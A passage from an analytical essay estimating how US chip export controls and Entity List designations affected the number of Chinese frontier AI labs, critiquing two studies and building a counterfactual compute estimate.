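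Listing reduced revenue by 58 per cent on average, total assets by 36 per cent and employment by 33 per cent. The losses grew over time, with revenue down by 35 per cent after one year and 82 per cent after five. But the study found no significant effect on the solvency ratio, a measure of whether a company can meet its long-term debts. Albertson and colleagues conclude that listing makes companies smaller but on average doesn't put them out of business.

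That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, as the study partly acknowledges. Only 149 of the 1,227 listed Chinese companies had enough data to be included, which required at least three years of records after a company joined the list. A company that closed within a year or two could not be in the sample. The study's separate measure of closures could not distinguish companies that failed from those that merely stopped reporting.

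The result also can't be applied directly to AI labs. Listing usually cuts a company off from all American goods, while the chip rules restrict particular products. A lab can also stop being a frontier developer without going bankrupt. 01.AI and Baichuan are still in business, and a company that lost half its revenue might well survive by giving up pre-training.

Z.ai is an exception to the average. The US government added it to the Entity List in January 2025, too late for the study to include it. A year later it raised money on the Hong Kong stock market, and its share price then rose sharply. One company's success during a boom doesn't disprove the average finding, but it suggests that losses among electronics makers are a poor guide to how being added to the Entity List affects an AI start-up.

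In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted how often programmers copied software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in the five weeks before and after four American policy announcements. These included the chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023 and the memory controls of December 2024. To isolate the effect on AI, they compared projects related to language models with other projects, in China and the United States.

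After the announcements, weekly copies per language-model project rose by 0.143 in the Chinese group and by 0.012 in the American group. Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese researchers shifted towards compute-saving methods after October 2022, relative to American researchers. They interpret both results as a turn towards open models that people can run and adapt for themselves, which could raise or lower the number of labs.

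The evidence that the announcements caused this is fairly weak. The study assigned activity to countries by the hour of the day and counted everything up to about 17:00 as Chinese. If those hours are in universal time, as GitHub's records normally are, the Chinese group includes most of Europe's working day. DeepSeek's V3 also came out in the five weeks after the December 2024 announcement, and it would have attracted Chinese programmers to language-model projects anyway.

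### How many labs without the controls?

If the United States had never restricted Nvidia's sales to China, the number of Chinese frontier labs would depend on how many more chips China would have bought, who would have bought them, and which additional labs could have paid for them.

Nvidia told investors in November 2023 that China and a few other restricted countries had provided 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue in recent quarters. Even without the controls, China's share would probably have fallen since then, because American companies have raised their spending quickly. If China had bought 15 to 20 per cent of the world's AI compute, it would have had 3 to 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. That is 0.2 to 1.2 million more than ChinaTalk's estimate of its actual total, which includes smuggled and rented chips. If ChinaTalk's estimate is too high, as seems likely,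 the controls reduced China's compute by more than this.

Platform companies would have bought most of the extra chips, as they dominated the H20 orders of early 2025. In the 2026 licence records, they account for 73 per cent of the chips with a known buyer. If they had taken three quarters of the extra compute, other companies would have received 50,000 to 300,000 H100e, enough for two to fifteen more labs with as much compute as DeepSeek reportedly had in mid-2026.

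Few companies could have paid for frontier training even without the controls. At $2 an hour each, 20,000 H100s cost about $350 million a year, or 25 times 01.AI's revenue. At its valuation from the end of 2024, Baichuan would have had to sell about an eighth of the company every year, which it might have managed for a year or two. StepFun, which was worth less at the time, would have found it harder. Baidu, Huawei and Xiaohongshu can afford a frontier lab, though more Nvidia chips might have helped any of them that are now too far behind.

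Without the controls, start-ups could also have rented chips from platform companies that had more than they needed. Rents would probably have been lower, and Moonshot would not have had to go abroad for Nvidia hardware. Easier renting is the strongest reason to expect that there would have been more labs, because it would have helped companies that couldn't buy chips themselves.

However, the same chips would have made the platform companies stronger competitors. Alibaba could have trained better Qwen models and still given them away, and ByteDance could have kept its prices low for longer. DeepSeek's early stockpile would have mattered less if everyone could have bought H100s. Provinces and state investors might have been less eager to fund local labs if access to American technology had seemed secure. These effects would have pushed some start-ups out of frontier training, just as competition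 with richer companies pushed out Inflection and Adept.

Without the controls, between nine and eleven Chinese labs would most likely have been within twelve months of the frontier in late 2026, compared with an actual number of probably nine. There might have been only seven or eight if competition from the platform companies had been the stronger effect, or twelve or thirteen if the weaker labs were held back mainly by a lack of chips. The controls had therefore probably reduced the number by no more than two, and possibly not at all.

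The export controls probably had a larger effect on how close the labs are to the frontier than on how many labs there are. With more chips, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance could have run more experiments and trained larger models, so more than the present two to five labs would probably be within six months of the frontier. AI Frontiers suggests that the controls may also have limited labs' capacity to serve customers more than their ability to build good models.

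This estimate doesn't cover the effects of the November 2026 rule on foreign data centres, which will take longer to appear. If Moonshot drops out of the count in 2027, lack of money will be a much less convincing explanation than it was for 01.AI, because Moonshot has been able to raise funds.
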